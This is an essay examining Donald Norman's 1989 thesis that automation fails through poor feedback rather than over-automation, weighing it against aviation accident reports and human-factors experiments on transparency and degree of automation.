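# Don Norman's thesis that automation fails through poor feedback, not over-automation

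## Norman's argument

Automation is equipment that does all or part of a task that a person used to do. In a short paper, *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the automated machines of the day worked well in normal conditions but gave their operators too little feedback, meaning information about what a system is doing, how hard it is working and whether something is wrong. When conditions went beyond what a machine could handle, its operators had to step in without knowing what it had been doing. Norman rejected the view, held by many people, that accidents in automated aircraft and factories result from over-automation, in which designers hand so much to machines that people can no longer step in when needed.

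The thesis makes three claims: that feedback is often poor, that poor feedback causes failures, and that the amount of automation is not to blame. The third does not follow from the first two, because someone can accept that feedback is often poor and that aircraft crash because of it, and still think that designers have automated too much.

Norman wrote the paper for a Royal Society discussion meeting on human factors in high-risk situations, held on 28 and 29 June 1989. The published version, Norman's *Problem of Automation* (1990), appeared in an Oxford University Press volume. Norman's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists two degrees in electrical engineering and a doctorate in mathematical psychology. He consulted on nuclear control room operators from 1981 to 1984, and in 1989 he was the founding chair of the cognitive science department at the University of California, San Diego. NASA's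 Ames Research Center supported the work with a grant to him and his colleague Edwin Hutchins, under a programme on aviation safety and automation.

### The complaint he answered

By the mid-1980s, both specialists and pilots were uneasy about automation. *Cockpit Automation* (1985) warned that machines had developed faster than people's ability to operate them dependably, and suggested that the equipment's reliability might be part of the problem. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, went further, arguing that people could not go on merely monitoring automatic devices and had to return to a more active role in control. An undated piece in the trade publication FlightGlobal gives a blunter version, common among pilots: "automation has gone too far".

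Norman fairly summarized the charge that too much automation takes people out of the loop, erodes their skills and lowers their morale. Supervisors are out of the loop when they no longer know the system's current state well enough to take over. Norman said he agreed with all these analyses, but he drew the opposite conclusion.

The debate draws on two earlier papers, neither of which is simply a complaint about too much automation. *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), which Wiener wrote with Renwick Curry of NASA, comes closer to being one. Wiener and Curry saw some reason to believe that cockpit automation had "already passed the point of optimality", which implies that there is a right amount. But they also thought it unrealistic to halt automation, expected large fuel savings from it, and credited an automatic ground-proximity warning with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into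 terrain. They also anticipated Norman's concern with feedback. Their first guideline for automated control is that the system should be easy for operators to interpret, and they listed as an open question whether a machine that changes its own configuration should inform the operator and give the reason.

Wiener and Curry also saw that designers can automate control and monitoring independently. A machine can control while a pilot monitors it, or monitor while a pilot controls. They associated the manual extreme with fatigue and high workload, and the automatic extreme with boredom, eroded competence and complacency, in which people who have come to expect a machine to work check it less. A flight training manager had written to them about good first officers who, after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, became passive when they moved to the older Boeing 707. His airline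 doubled their en-route training time. Nothing in his letter suggests that the L-1011 had given those officers too little information.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must still monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but they are poorly placed to do either. Even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill decays without use, so a once-expert operator may make the process oscillate when taking over. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. At manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their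 shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge's paradox is that automation gives the operator a job "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". She did not conclude that there was too much automation, and she thought solving the problem might take more technological ingenuity than automation itself had. Yet most of the harms she lists arise because a person has stopped doing the work, and a better display would not obviously undo them. Norman credits her with the irony that automatic equipment helps least when the workload is highest. Her points about decaying skill and failing vigilance are harder to reconcile with his thesis, and he mentions the loss of manual skill only in passing.

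### Why good correction conceals trouble

A control loop is the cycle of comparing a system's actual state with the desired one and correcting the difference. A pilot flying by hand is part of that loop. He sees the nose drift, presses a pedal, and sees the nose come back. He also feels how hard he has to press. When an autopilot takes his place, it still corrects the drift, but he no longer feels the effort this takes. The instruments show him the result of the correction, which the autopilot is meant to keep constant.

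A toy example, not Norman's own, illustrates the consequence. A corrector can supply at most 20 units of correction, and a disturbance grows by 5 units a minute. The instruments show only the part of the disturbance that the corrector fails to cancel.

| Minute | Disturbance | Correction supplied | Error on the instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
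| 3 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The instruments stay steady for four minutes. The operator sees the first sign of trouble only when the corrector has reached its limit and control is lost. An alarm on the instrument reading would not help, because the reading does not change until after minute four. If the machine had reported how much effort the corrector was using, the operator could have seen the problem at minute two, when the corrector had reached half its capacity and two minutes remained.

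This is silent compensation, in which a machine corrects a growing fault without indicating it. Six years before Norman, Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems also monitor the variables they control for unusual movement. Wiener and Curry had noticed a related problem in autopilots that fail too "gracefully". One disengaged so gently over the Atlantic that a Boeing 707 lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered the aircraft.

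### Three flights and two thought experiments

Norman begins with two flights, one with a failing engine and one with a fuel leak, on which the autopilot compensated for a growing imbalance while the crew suspected nothing. He then describes a commuter flight on which a first officer failed to realise that his captain was incapacitated. Norman calls this case an important piece of evidence because the same breakdown occurred without any automation.

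In Norman's thought experiments, one captain hands control to an autopilot and another hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. Norman says that both flights are automated from the captain's point of view, since someone or something else is doing the work. If a fault develops slowly, the autopilot will compensate for it and the crew will notice only by chance. The first officer will probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Both captains have given up control, but only the second stays informed, so Norman concludes that the lack of feedback causes the harm.

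He finds support in the fuel leak. The flight engineer on that aircraft did not understand a gauge reading, but he mentioned it to the captain, and that was enough to start the captain looking. Hutchins had similarly found that constant talk in navigation teams kept everyone informed, trained newcomers and caught errors. Norman adds that an operator can form a picture of a machine only from what the machine, its surroundings and its instructions show him. He borrows an example from Shoshana Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill. The operators had once walked the floor, where they could smell and hear the process, but now sat above it in a soundproofed glass room with meters that did not replace the information they had lost.

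Norman thinks competent engineers build such uninformative machines partly from insensitivity and partly for a reason he calls perfectly natural. A designer who has to automate a function is finished when the device performs it, and the device can do that without reporting what it is doing. Only the operator needs those reports, and perfect automation would need no operator. Operators are there only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen.

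### The trouble with half-clever machines

Norman's argument goes beyond better displays to the intelligence of the machine. He wrote that automation in 1989 was at an intermediate level, powerful enough to take control away from people but too weak to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed as a colleague would. He argued that this is the worst combination, so designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so. His "new irony" is that the troubles people blame on over-automation come from automation that is not powerful enough.

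Wiener and Curry had made a similar point about reliability. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect faults and become good at handling them, while very reliable equipment seldom needs intervention. Equipment of middling reliability "may be quite insidious", because people come to trust it and are unprepared when it fails. Wiener and Curry attributed the danger to misplaced trust and Norman attributes it to a lack of feedback, but both place the greatest danger somewhere in the middle.

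Norman thinks alarms are a bad solution. Each instrument has a single threshold, and a buzzer sounds when a reading crosses it. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747, and pointed out that one fault can set off many of them, some misleading. In the toy corrector example, an alarm set at 10 units gives warning at minute two, but if ordinary gusts sometimes call for 12 units, it will also go off on every rough day, and the crew will learn to ignore it. Norman wants continual, unobtrusive information that adapts to the people and the problem. He admits that attempts to provide it had tended to irritate as much as inform, like a back-seat driver, and that nobody yet knew how to do it properly.

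Norman also concedes that a machine that monitors itself would be hard to build. Any competent programmer could write a routine to detect increasing rudder correction, or fuel loss of a known kind, but the next fault will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To notice all such anomalies, such as one tank emptying when only another should be feeding the engines, a machine would need knowledge of the aircraft and a way to reason about what its control settings imply. Artificial intelligence laboratories were working on this when he wrote, but had no general solution.

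If nobody could build the more intelligent machine, then for unforeseen faults, people in 1989 could follow only the half of Norman's advice that called for less intelligent automation. He does say near the start of the paper that operations would improve with a better form of automation or "by removing some existing automation". This is awkward for his thesis because a critic of over-automation would readily accept the second option.

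### Does the argument hold?

The commuter flight supports Norman's thesis less than he suggests. It shows that this kind of breakdown can happen without automation, but not that the amount of automation is harmless. The flight does give some support to the claim that poor feedback causes failures, because the captain was controlling the plane and reported nothing to the first officer, who was in effect supervising him. But this captain rarely answered his first officer even when well, so his silence also had a social cause.

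The thought experiments also change two things at once, because Norman compares a silent autopilot with a first officer who both talks and flies by hand. The first officer notices the growing correction because he is making it, and if the captain has to act, someone at the controls already knows the state of the aircraft. Separating the effect of talk from that of manual control would also require a silent first officer and, above all, a talking autopilot. If feedback is all that matters, a captain should do as well with an autopilot that reports its rising effort as with a first officer who does. The captain with the talking autopilot should still do worse if the amount of automation matters too, because nobody aboard has a hand on the controls. Norman gives no evidence on that comparison, though he wrote in a footnote that he planned to test the two thought experiments in a formal experiment.

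Bainbridge's point about decaying skills is one reason to expect the amount of automation to matter in its own right, too. Another comes from research on driving by Stanton, Young and Walker, in *The psychology of driving automation*, a discussion with Norman. They argue that attentional resources depend on the demands of the task, rather than being a fixed stock that automation frees for other uses. If these resources shrink when demand does, a person with little to do may have less attention to give to the machine's feedback, and automating more of the task would then make even well-designed feedback less effective.

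Much of the disagreement is about the word "culprit". In the toy example, either a report of the effort used or a person making the correction by hand and feeling it grow would have prevented the loss of control. The missing report and the handover to automation were therefore both causes, and calling one the culprit mostly means saying we should change it. Norman has a decent case for changing the feedback, since automation had improved fuel economy and coincided with falling accident rates. That case rests on benefits and drawbacks, and doesn't rule out automation as a cause.

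The amount of automation matters in Norman's own theory too. If intermediate automation is the worst kind, then moving a system from low to intermediate makes things worse, and the critics are right about that change. They and Norman disagree about what happens when automation increases further. Norman can reply that "intermediate" refers to the machine's intelligence, not the share of the task it performs, but he combines the two when he describes the intermediate machine as "powerful enough to take over control".

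The hardest problem is what "feedback" means. Norman concedes that none of his three cases involved a lack of information in the technical sense. The autopilots worked by moving the same controls that pilots use, so the control wheel had been turning in front of the crews. The feedback, he writes, was "potentially available, but it was not attended to properly". Schwartz and Gilhooly's *Book reviews* (1991), an early notice of the volume, says that the autopilot in the fuel-leak case gave the crew no feedback and that they were unaware of the problem until they switched it off. This account omits the turned wheel, which the captain had seen before he ordered the autopilot off. The mistake is easy to make because Norman's argument depends on "feedback" meaning information that gets noticed, while his title suggests something that a machine either supplies or does not.

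Whether the thesis can be refuted depends on what "feedback" means. If it means information on display, Norman's own cases refute the thesis. If it means information that people notice, any crew that missed something lacked feedback by definition, so no accident in which people were caught unawares could count against him. Even a complacent crew that had stopped looking at an excellent display would count in his favour.

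An experimenter could test Norman's claim that the amount of automation is not the problem by defining good feedback before seeing the results. The first step would be to design a display that reports the machine's effort and check with a separate group that people notice and understand it. Only then would the experimenter vary how much of the task the machine performs. Norman's claim would survive if people with that display took over as well from a machine doing nearly everything as from one doing a little. It would fail if people who could say exactly what the machine was doing, and how hard it was working, still took over worse when it had been doing more of the task.

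## What accident and incident reports show

Two of Norman's three cases are short summaries of official accident investigations, and the third is a crew member's account. All three are more complicated than his summaries suggest.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, with 274 people aboard. It rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before the captain regained control. The dive seriously injured two people and tore off large parts of the horizontal tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorder.

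It began in light turbulence, when an automatic speed-management system pulled the four throttles back and then pushed them forward again. Three engines sped up, but engine 4, the outermost on the right, "hung" at low power. About a minute and a half later it flamed out. When there is more thrust on the left, an aircraft's nose swings right and its right wing tends to drop. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin, but this autopilot couldn't control the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel left, by at most 22.9 degrees, to move surfaces on the wings.

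| Time | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Throttles advance, engine 4 hangs | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | Engine 4 still hung | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | Engine 4 has flamed out | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | Autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Aircraft rolling slowly right | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | Captain has just released the altitude hold | 22° left | 23° right |
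| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 20° left | 64° right |

For nearly three minutes the aircraft seemed steady. Its heading changed by only about 4 degrees, and the attitude indicator, which displays pitch and bank against an artificial horizon, showed level wings or a slight bank to the left, away from the failed engine. The falling airspeed was the one sign of trouble the captain was watching. Holding the wings level without the rudder makes an aircraft slip sideways, which adds drag, so the autopilot's correction made the aircraft lose speed faster.

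The captain tried to lower the nose through the autopilot, then disconnected it 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine hung. The aircraft kept rolling and entered cloud. When the horizon lines on their instruments swung to vertical, the pilots thought the instruments had failed, but the board found no evidence of a failure and concluded that the crew had become disoriented.

This is a clear case of silent compensation. The board concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The flight engineer had told the captain about the engine, and the board found him "totally cognizant" of it, but the captain did not know how far the autopilot had turned the wheel. Norman wrote instead that the crew was unaware of the developing problem, a difference that matters to his argument.

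Norman also wrote that once the autopilot had reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The board thought the crew had more than enough time, counting from the loss of thrust. Even counting from the autopilot's limit, as Norman does, the captain had 67 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. For the last 52 seconds, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right. The captain was fixed on his speed and did not look at the attitude indicator, which is beside the airspeed indicator.

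The captain's first officer also spoke up, as the first officer does in Norman's thought experiment. He told the captain that the speed was falling and, later, that the aircraft was banking right. But he had been busy on the radio asking for a lower altitude, and he gave the second warning only around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

The captain could have used the wheel as a gauge. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots who lost an engine on autopilot were to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and then disengage the autopilot. The captain used no rudder and did not regularly scan the wheel.

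The board gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It thought he would probably have been more alert to the uneven thrust if he had been flying by hand. A warning that sounded when the autopilot had used half the available wheel movement might also have helped, since it would have come at least 100 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. But he was already overlooking a main instrument next to the one he was watching, so he might have missed or misread the warning too, whereas a wheel that he had to hold over by force would have been harder to ignore.

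The board also cited two DC-10 landings, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, in which the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Both crews kept using an automatic speed control during the approach although the airspeed was well above the speed they had set. The airspeed indicator showed the discrepancy, but the crews trusted the automation anyway, which is closer to complacency than to a lack of feedback.

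### A captain who did not answer

Norman's example of an accident without automation is the crash of an Air New England Twin Otter at Hyannis, Massachusetts, on the foggy night of 17 June 1979. The aircraft flew into woods 1.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing the captain, who was at the controls. The other nine people aboard survived. According to the summary in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the first officer testified that he made seven callouts on the way down and that the captain acknowledged none. The last was "100 feet below", meaning below the height at which the crew should have abandoned the approach unless they could see the runway environment. He then looked outside because he believed the captain had the approach lights in sight.

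Norman described the captain as the airline's president. Twin Otter World's *msn 245*, a history of the airframe, lists him as vice-president. So does *Down Around Midnight* (2013), a blog post about a memoir by passenger Robert Sabbag. The difference hardly affects Norman's argument, since a new first officer would hesitate to challenge a captain in either position.

The captain's condition matters more. Norman wrote that the captain was incapacitated, "possibly even dead from a heart attack". The NTSB could not establish conclusively why the crew failed to react, though it believed that the captain's "degraded physiological condition" had seriously impaired him. He was 61 and at the end of a 14-hour day. The crew had been rostered for 12 flights, and according to the Aviation Safety Network, he was visibly upset when they finished those and he learned they had four more to fly. If he was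 exhausted but conscious, the first officer was supervising someone who was flying badly, and bad flying is harder to recognize than a collapse.

The first officer had information that did not come from the captain. In a passage that Norman quotes, the NTSB said the steep path, rate of descent and high airspeed should have concerned him. Airline rules also required pilots to acknowledge callouts, and if this captain usually did so, his silence would have been a warning.

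Norman also quotes the NTSB's account of an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control. The longest delay was longer than the time between the hung engine and the autopilot disconnection in the China Airlines incident. The study supports Norman's point that people can fail to take over from a silent human just as they can from a silent machine. It is weaker evidence about feedback in particular, because the delay includes both the time first officers took to notice the problem and the time they took to act on it.

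Robert Besco (1990), a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, discussed both parts of that delay in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*. He wrote that captains constantly watch their subordinates for poor performance, but that airlines had begun formally training subordinates to watch captains only in the previous decade. A slow decline is also much harder to detect than sudden illness. Copilots had no universally accepted procedure for taking over, and those who challenged a captain risked reprisals. Besco recommended a detailed briefing before each critical phase of flight to give the copilot a standard for judging the captain, which would improve feedback in Norman's sense. He also wanted management support and rehearsed steps for intervening, which would help a copilot who has seen the problem but is afraid to act.

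### Reading the control wheel

Norman took the fuel leak case, which ended better, from a February 1987 report in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme in which the people involved describe incidents themselves. Shortly after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer told the captain that all three engines were drawing from tank 2 but that tank 3 was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right, and he told the first officer to turn off the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. By the time the second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing, the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

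The autopilot had hidden the leak's effect on the aircraft's balance, but the fuel gauge had shown the leak itself. The wheel also indicated the problem once someone had a reason to look at it, whereas nobody had read it on the China Airlines flight. The crew then confirmed the problem by switching off the autopilot, so here removing automation gave them feedback. Norman thought that without the second officer's remark the crew might have discovered the leak too late. That is plausible, but a single reporter's account isn't enough to establish it.

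On a later flight, the control wheel may have misled the pilot. Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people aboard. According to the 2022 final report from Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the aircraft's autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, had a recurring fault whose cause mechanics had not found. During the climb the autothrottle had to reduce power, but friction or binding in the mechanism held the right lever in place, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever further back to compensate. The right engine then pushed harder than the left, which turned the aircraft left, and the autopilot countered by turning the wheel right.

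The 737 had an automatic monitor for this fault, which was supposed to disconnect the autothrottle when the wing controls had to compensate too much for uneven thrust. The monitor acted late, while the imbalance grew, because it was receiving too low a reading for the position of the spoilers, the wing panels that help the aircraft roll. A bad input thus delayed the kind of single-purpose routine that Norman had thought easy to write.

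The levers stand side by side between the two pilots, so the split was in plain view. Yet in seven earlier splits, the pilots noticed only after other signs appeared. The committee thought that complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, might have weakened the crew's monitoring on the final flight.

It also suggested a reason the pilot's response made matters worse. The aircraft was rolling left while the wheel was turned right. A pilot who was not watching the attitude indicator closely might have assumed that the aircraft was banking too far right and steered left. The wheel shows the correction, which is opposite to the disturbance, so someone who looks at it only in an emergency can easily read it backwards. A useful display of effort would therefore also have to show the disturbance the machine is correcting.

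Training mattered as well. The Indonesian committee cited the lack of national guidance on training pilots to recover from upsets. The China Airlines captain's simulator training had not included recovery from unusual attitudes, and the NTSB found that the major US carriers' courses were similar.

### Icing and the choice of remedy

Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer 120 turboprop, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997 while approaching Detroit, killing all 29 people aboard. According to the NTSB's 1998 report, a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the aircraft as it slowed for the approach. During a left turn, the autopilot applied more and more right wheel to stop the bank from steepening. It disconnected automatically when the bank became too steep, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that was already going out of control.

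The board concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and responded in time. But it placed the main blame on the Federal Aviation Administration's inadequate standards for certifying aircraft to fly in ice.

The board recommended that crews of turboprop airliners turn off the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they switched on the anti-ice systems. It also recommended an audible warning when an aircraft's bank or pitch exceeded the limits that its autopilot could command. The first recommendation is what a critic of over-automation would prescribe. The second adds feedback, but Norman would have found it inadequate because the warning depends on bank and pitch, so the autopilot could be compensating heavily for ice without setting it off.

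The accident does not show which remedy is better, because no crew flew the same approach with a display of how hard the autopilot was working. The closest comparison is with two flights the China Airlines aircraft made in the preceding four days, when its fourth engine also lost thrust at high altitude. Both times the crew descended, restarted the engine and carried on. The cockpit was the same, so any faults it had did not make a loss of control inevitable. The logbook entries do not show whether those crews left the autopilot on.

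Case reports are also a poor guide to how often silent compensation causes harm, because autopilots correct for small disturbances on every flight and almost nobody reports the flights on which this works. Investigators' own collections have a similar bias. One NTSB study of crew performance covered 36 accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990, all chosen because the board had cited the crew, so it left out crews who noticed the problem in time.

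Even within a single accident, investigators know much more about the controls than about what the pilots noticed. The NTSB wrote that an error of attention or perception "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage". On China Airlines 006, the flight recorder preserved the control wheel's movement, but the cockpit voice recorder held only 30 minutes and had recorded over the upset by the time the aircraft landed. The board had to rely largely on the memories of the captain and his crew to determine what he was looking at.

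## Experiments on feedback and on the amount of automation

While writing his paper, Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a full-motion Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer had read the report of the real incident, in which the turned control wheel revealed the leak, but he still didn't notice that the wheel had turned. Norman thought normal cockpit work had drawn attention elsewhere, and the team's later analysis suggested that the wheel was not a very noticeable clue anyway.

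One informal trial cannot show how often crews miss the wheel, but it suggests that telling crews to look harder is a poor remedy, since this man knew about the sign and overlooked it. Norman planned a careful replication and a formal experiment on his two thought experiments. His later pieces on automated cars return to the argument but report no result. The evidence must therefore come from other people's experiments, few of which were designed to settle his dispute.

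### Making the machine's actions noticeable

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together simulator studies, surveys and incident reports about airline crews. They define an automation surprise as an automated system doing something its crew did not expect, such as flying past the point where the descent should have begun. It starts when the pilots' idea of what the system is set up to do no longer matches its actual settings, sometimes because the system has changed mode without a direct command. Crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that showed the mode, and by then they could have too little time to recover.

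Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work a person needs to interpret the data. Their test of a set of displays is whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. Experimenters can use this test to avoid the circularity in Norman's use of "feedback". The 727's control wheel would do badly on it.

Two experiments from Sarter's group changed the feedback but kept the automation the same. Sklar and Sarter (1999) compared visual and vibrating cues for unexpected changes in an automated cockpit system. Pilots who received vibrations detected more of the changes and responded faster than pilots who had only the visual display. Nikolic and Sarter (2001) found a similar advantage for visual cues placed in peripheral vision. Only the feedback varied, so it must explain the difference in detection.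 But detecting a mode change is only the first step in taking over, and a pilot who notices the change may still be out of practice at flying.

Three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear plant simulators come closer to real work. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) reported them in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Transparency means designing a system so that its user can see its state, actions and reasons. In the first two experiments, the researchers added transparency to automatic devices that act on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that hold a pressure steady and interlocks that block unsafe actions. Crews performed better with the added transparency. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the researchers found no such benefit.

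Of all these studies, this set comes closest to testing Norman's thesis, and the results do not fit it well. Transparency helped with devices that do small local jobs, but not with a machine that had taken over the operators' procedures. If that pattern is general, feedback helps least where the machine does most. However, the third experiment also used a different kind of display, which may explain why transparency did not help there. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to test good and bad feedback at both low and high levels of automation.

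More information can also do harm. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They also point to electronic stability control in cars, which silently compensates for lost traction and saves thousands of lives a year. Silent compensation is not always a fault. It is acceptable here because the driver does not help run stability control and could do little with a report in the time available.

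Norman's account allows for this case, since he held that people need feedback because they may have to step in. It is hard to know when they will have to. Skraaning and colleagues describe how Boeing assumed that an automatic nose-lowering function on the 737 MAX would run reliably in the background, and left it out of the crew manual. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the function, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand.

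More recent work on people using automated advice supports a modest version of the feedback claim. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose the level of transparency brought no gain over a fixed setting.

### Changing how much the machine does

Barry Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, describes an early comparison in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge. Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. A person controlling by hand also feels how the system responds, so the comparison changes the feedback along with the automation, as Norman's thought experiments do. The result is therefore not clear evidence against automation itself.

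Later researchers compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task, and which stages of it, the machine performs. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump itself. Each later stage counts as more automation, and so does a larger machine role within a stage. This work led to the hypothesis that more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. It is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that its main support is their 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 18 experiments.

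Too few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used ranks in the meta-analysis. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, giving two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to +1. In an experiment with three degrees of automation, tau is 1 if performance improves significantly at each step. It is 0.82 if performance is significantly better only at the highest degree, whether the improvement is large or small. The researchers averaged these values across experiments and got the following results.

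| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The harm after failure is smaller and was found in five of nine experiments. The loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next, only just reached statistical significance, and the fall in workload narrowly missed significance.

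The ranking took no account of feedback, so these figures cannot settle the dispute. The more automated systems may also have shown their operators less, or given them less reason to look. The researchers did check whether clearer displays of the automated process reduced the trade-off. They found no relation, but had too few experiments to conclude that displays make no difference. According to slides on a NASA site, more automation brings greater problems when it fails, but transparency can mitigate them. This is close to Norman's view, though he would not have accepted the first claim so readily.

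A display might not be enough, because the harm after failure looked much worse when automation crossed the boundary between helping people understand a situation and choosing the action for them. The average tau for performance after failure was −0.90 across that boundary. The researchers suggest that people understand a situation better when they actively choose what to do, just as they remember words better when they have produced them themselves. If so, even an excellent report of the machine's choice would leave operators less prepared than if they had chosen themselves. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule.

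The experiments also bear on Norman's claim that intermediate automation is the worst kind. Endsley and Kiris (1995), whose experiment is among the 18, suggested nearly the opposite, that a medium level of automation best preserves situation awareness and the ability to resume manual control. The meta-analysis found no such optimum, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. The experiments varied the machine's share of the work rather than its intelligence, but their results don't show recovery improving again as that share approaches the whole task.

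### The argument over nuclear crews

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerized procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, performance after a failure did not get worse, workload did not change, and situation awareness went up.

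Wickens and colleagues objected that the study tested a stuck-open valve in the plant while the procedure system went on working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. Operators with a working procedure system might well manage a plant fault better. Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of situation awareness, which was based on how important operators said various plant readings were, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased.

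These are good objections to the study as a test of the lumberjack effect. But the stuck valve is the more relevant kind of failure for Norman's thesis, because in both of his autopilot cases something else on the aircraft failed while the autopilot kept working. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that a machine can do more of the work without making people worse at handling a fault elsewhere in the system. The procedure system was not compensating for the valve, however, so the result does not show that people would cope as well if the machine hid the fault.

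Their case rests on more than one experiment. Two years earlier, in the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four nuclear studies and compared two of them with experiments on air traffic controllers and military personnel. In this comparison, no experiment that measured performance after a failure found that performance declined with more automation. In another of the nuclear studies, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and crews unfamiliar with such a system helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable events. After experts had examined these, they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

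Some of this evidence is weak as well. One of the two procedure experiments found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, but its participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated system. The study of plant start-up did not include a less automated condition for comparison. Wickens and colleagues rightly insist that failing to find harm in small, noisy studies does not show that there is none. They also accept that their meta-analysis contained little work with real operators, and that it is an open question whether the trade-off holds in complex settings.

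Other studies of complex work do not settle the question. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies and found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness, the reverse of what Jamieson and Skraaning found. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation increased, even when operations were disrupted, and that performance differed least from person to person when automation was highest. They thought a middle level of automation could provide much of the benefit at lower cost. Overall, the laboratory experiments provide some evidence that the amount of automation matters after a failure, but the experiments with professionals cast doubt on whether the effect is large or universal.

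### Why capable machines need more feedback

Norman hoped that a more intelligent machine would keep people informed as a colleague does. Woods and Sarter also took a good human team as their model, and they too rejected over-automation as a diagnosis, along with "human error". They preferred to describe these accidents as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. But they expected more capable machines to cause trouble unless designers also made them more observable. A machine with more autonomy and authority can do more things that nobody has just asked it to do, so its users have more to keep track of.

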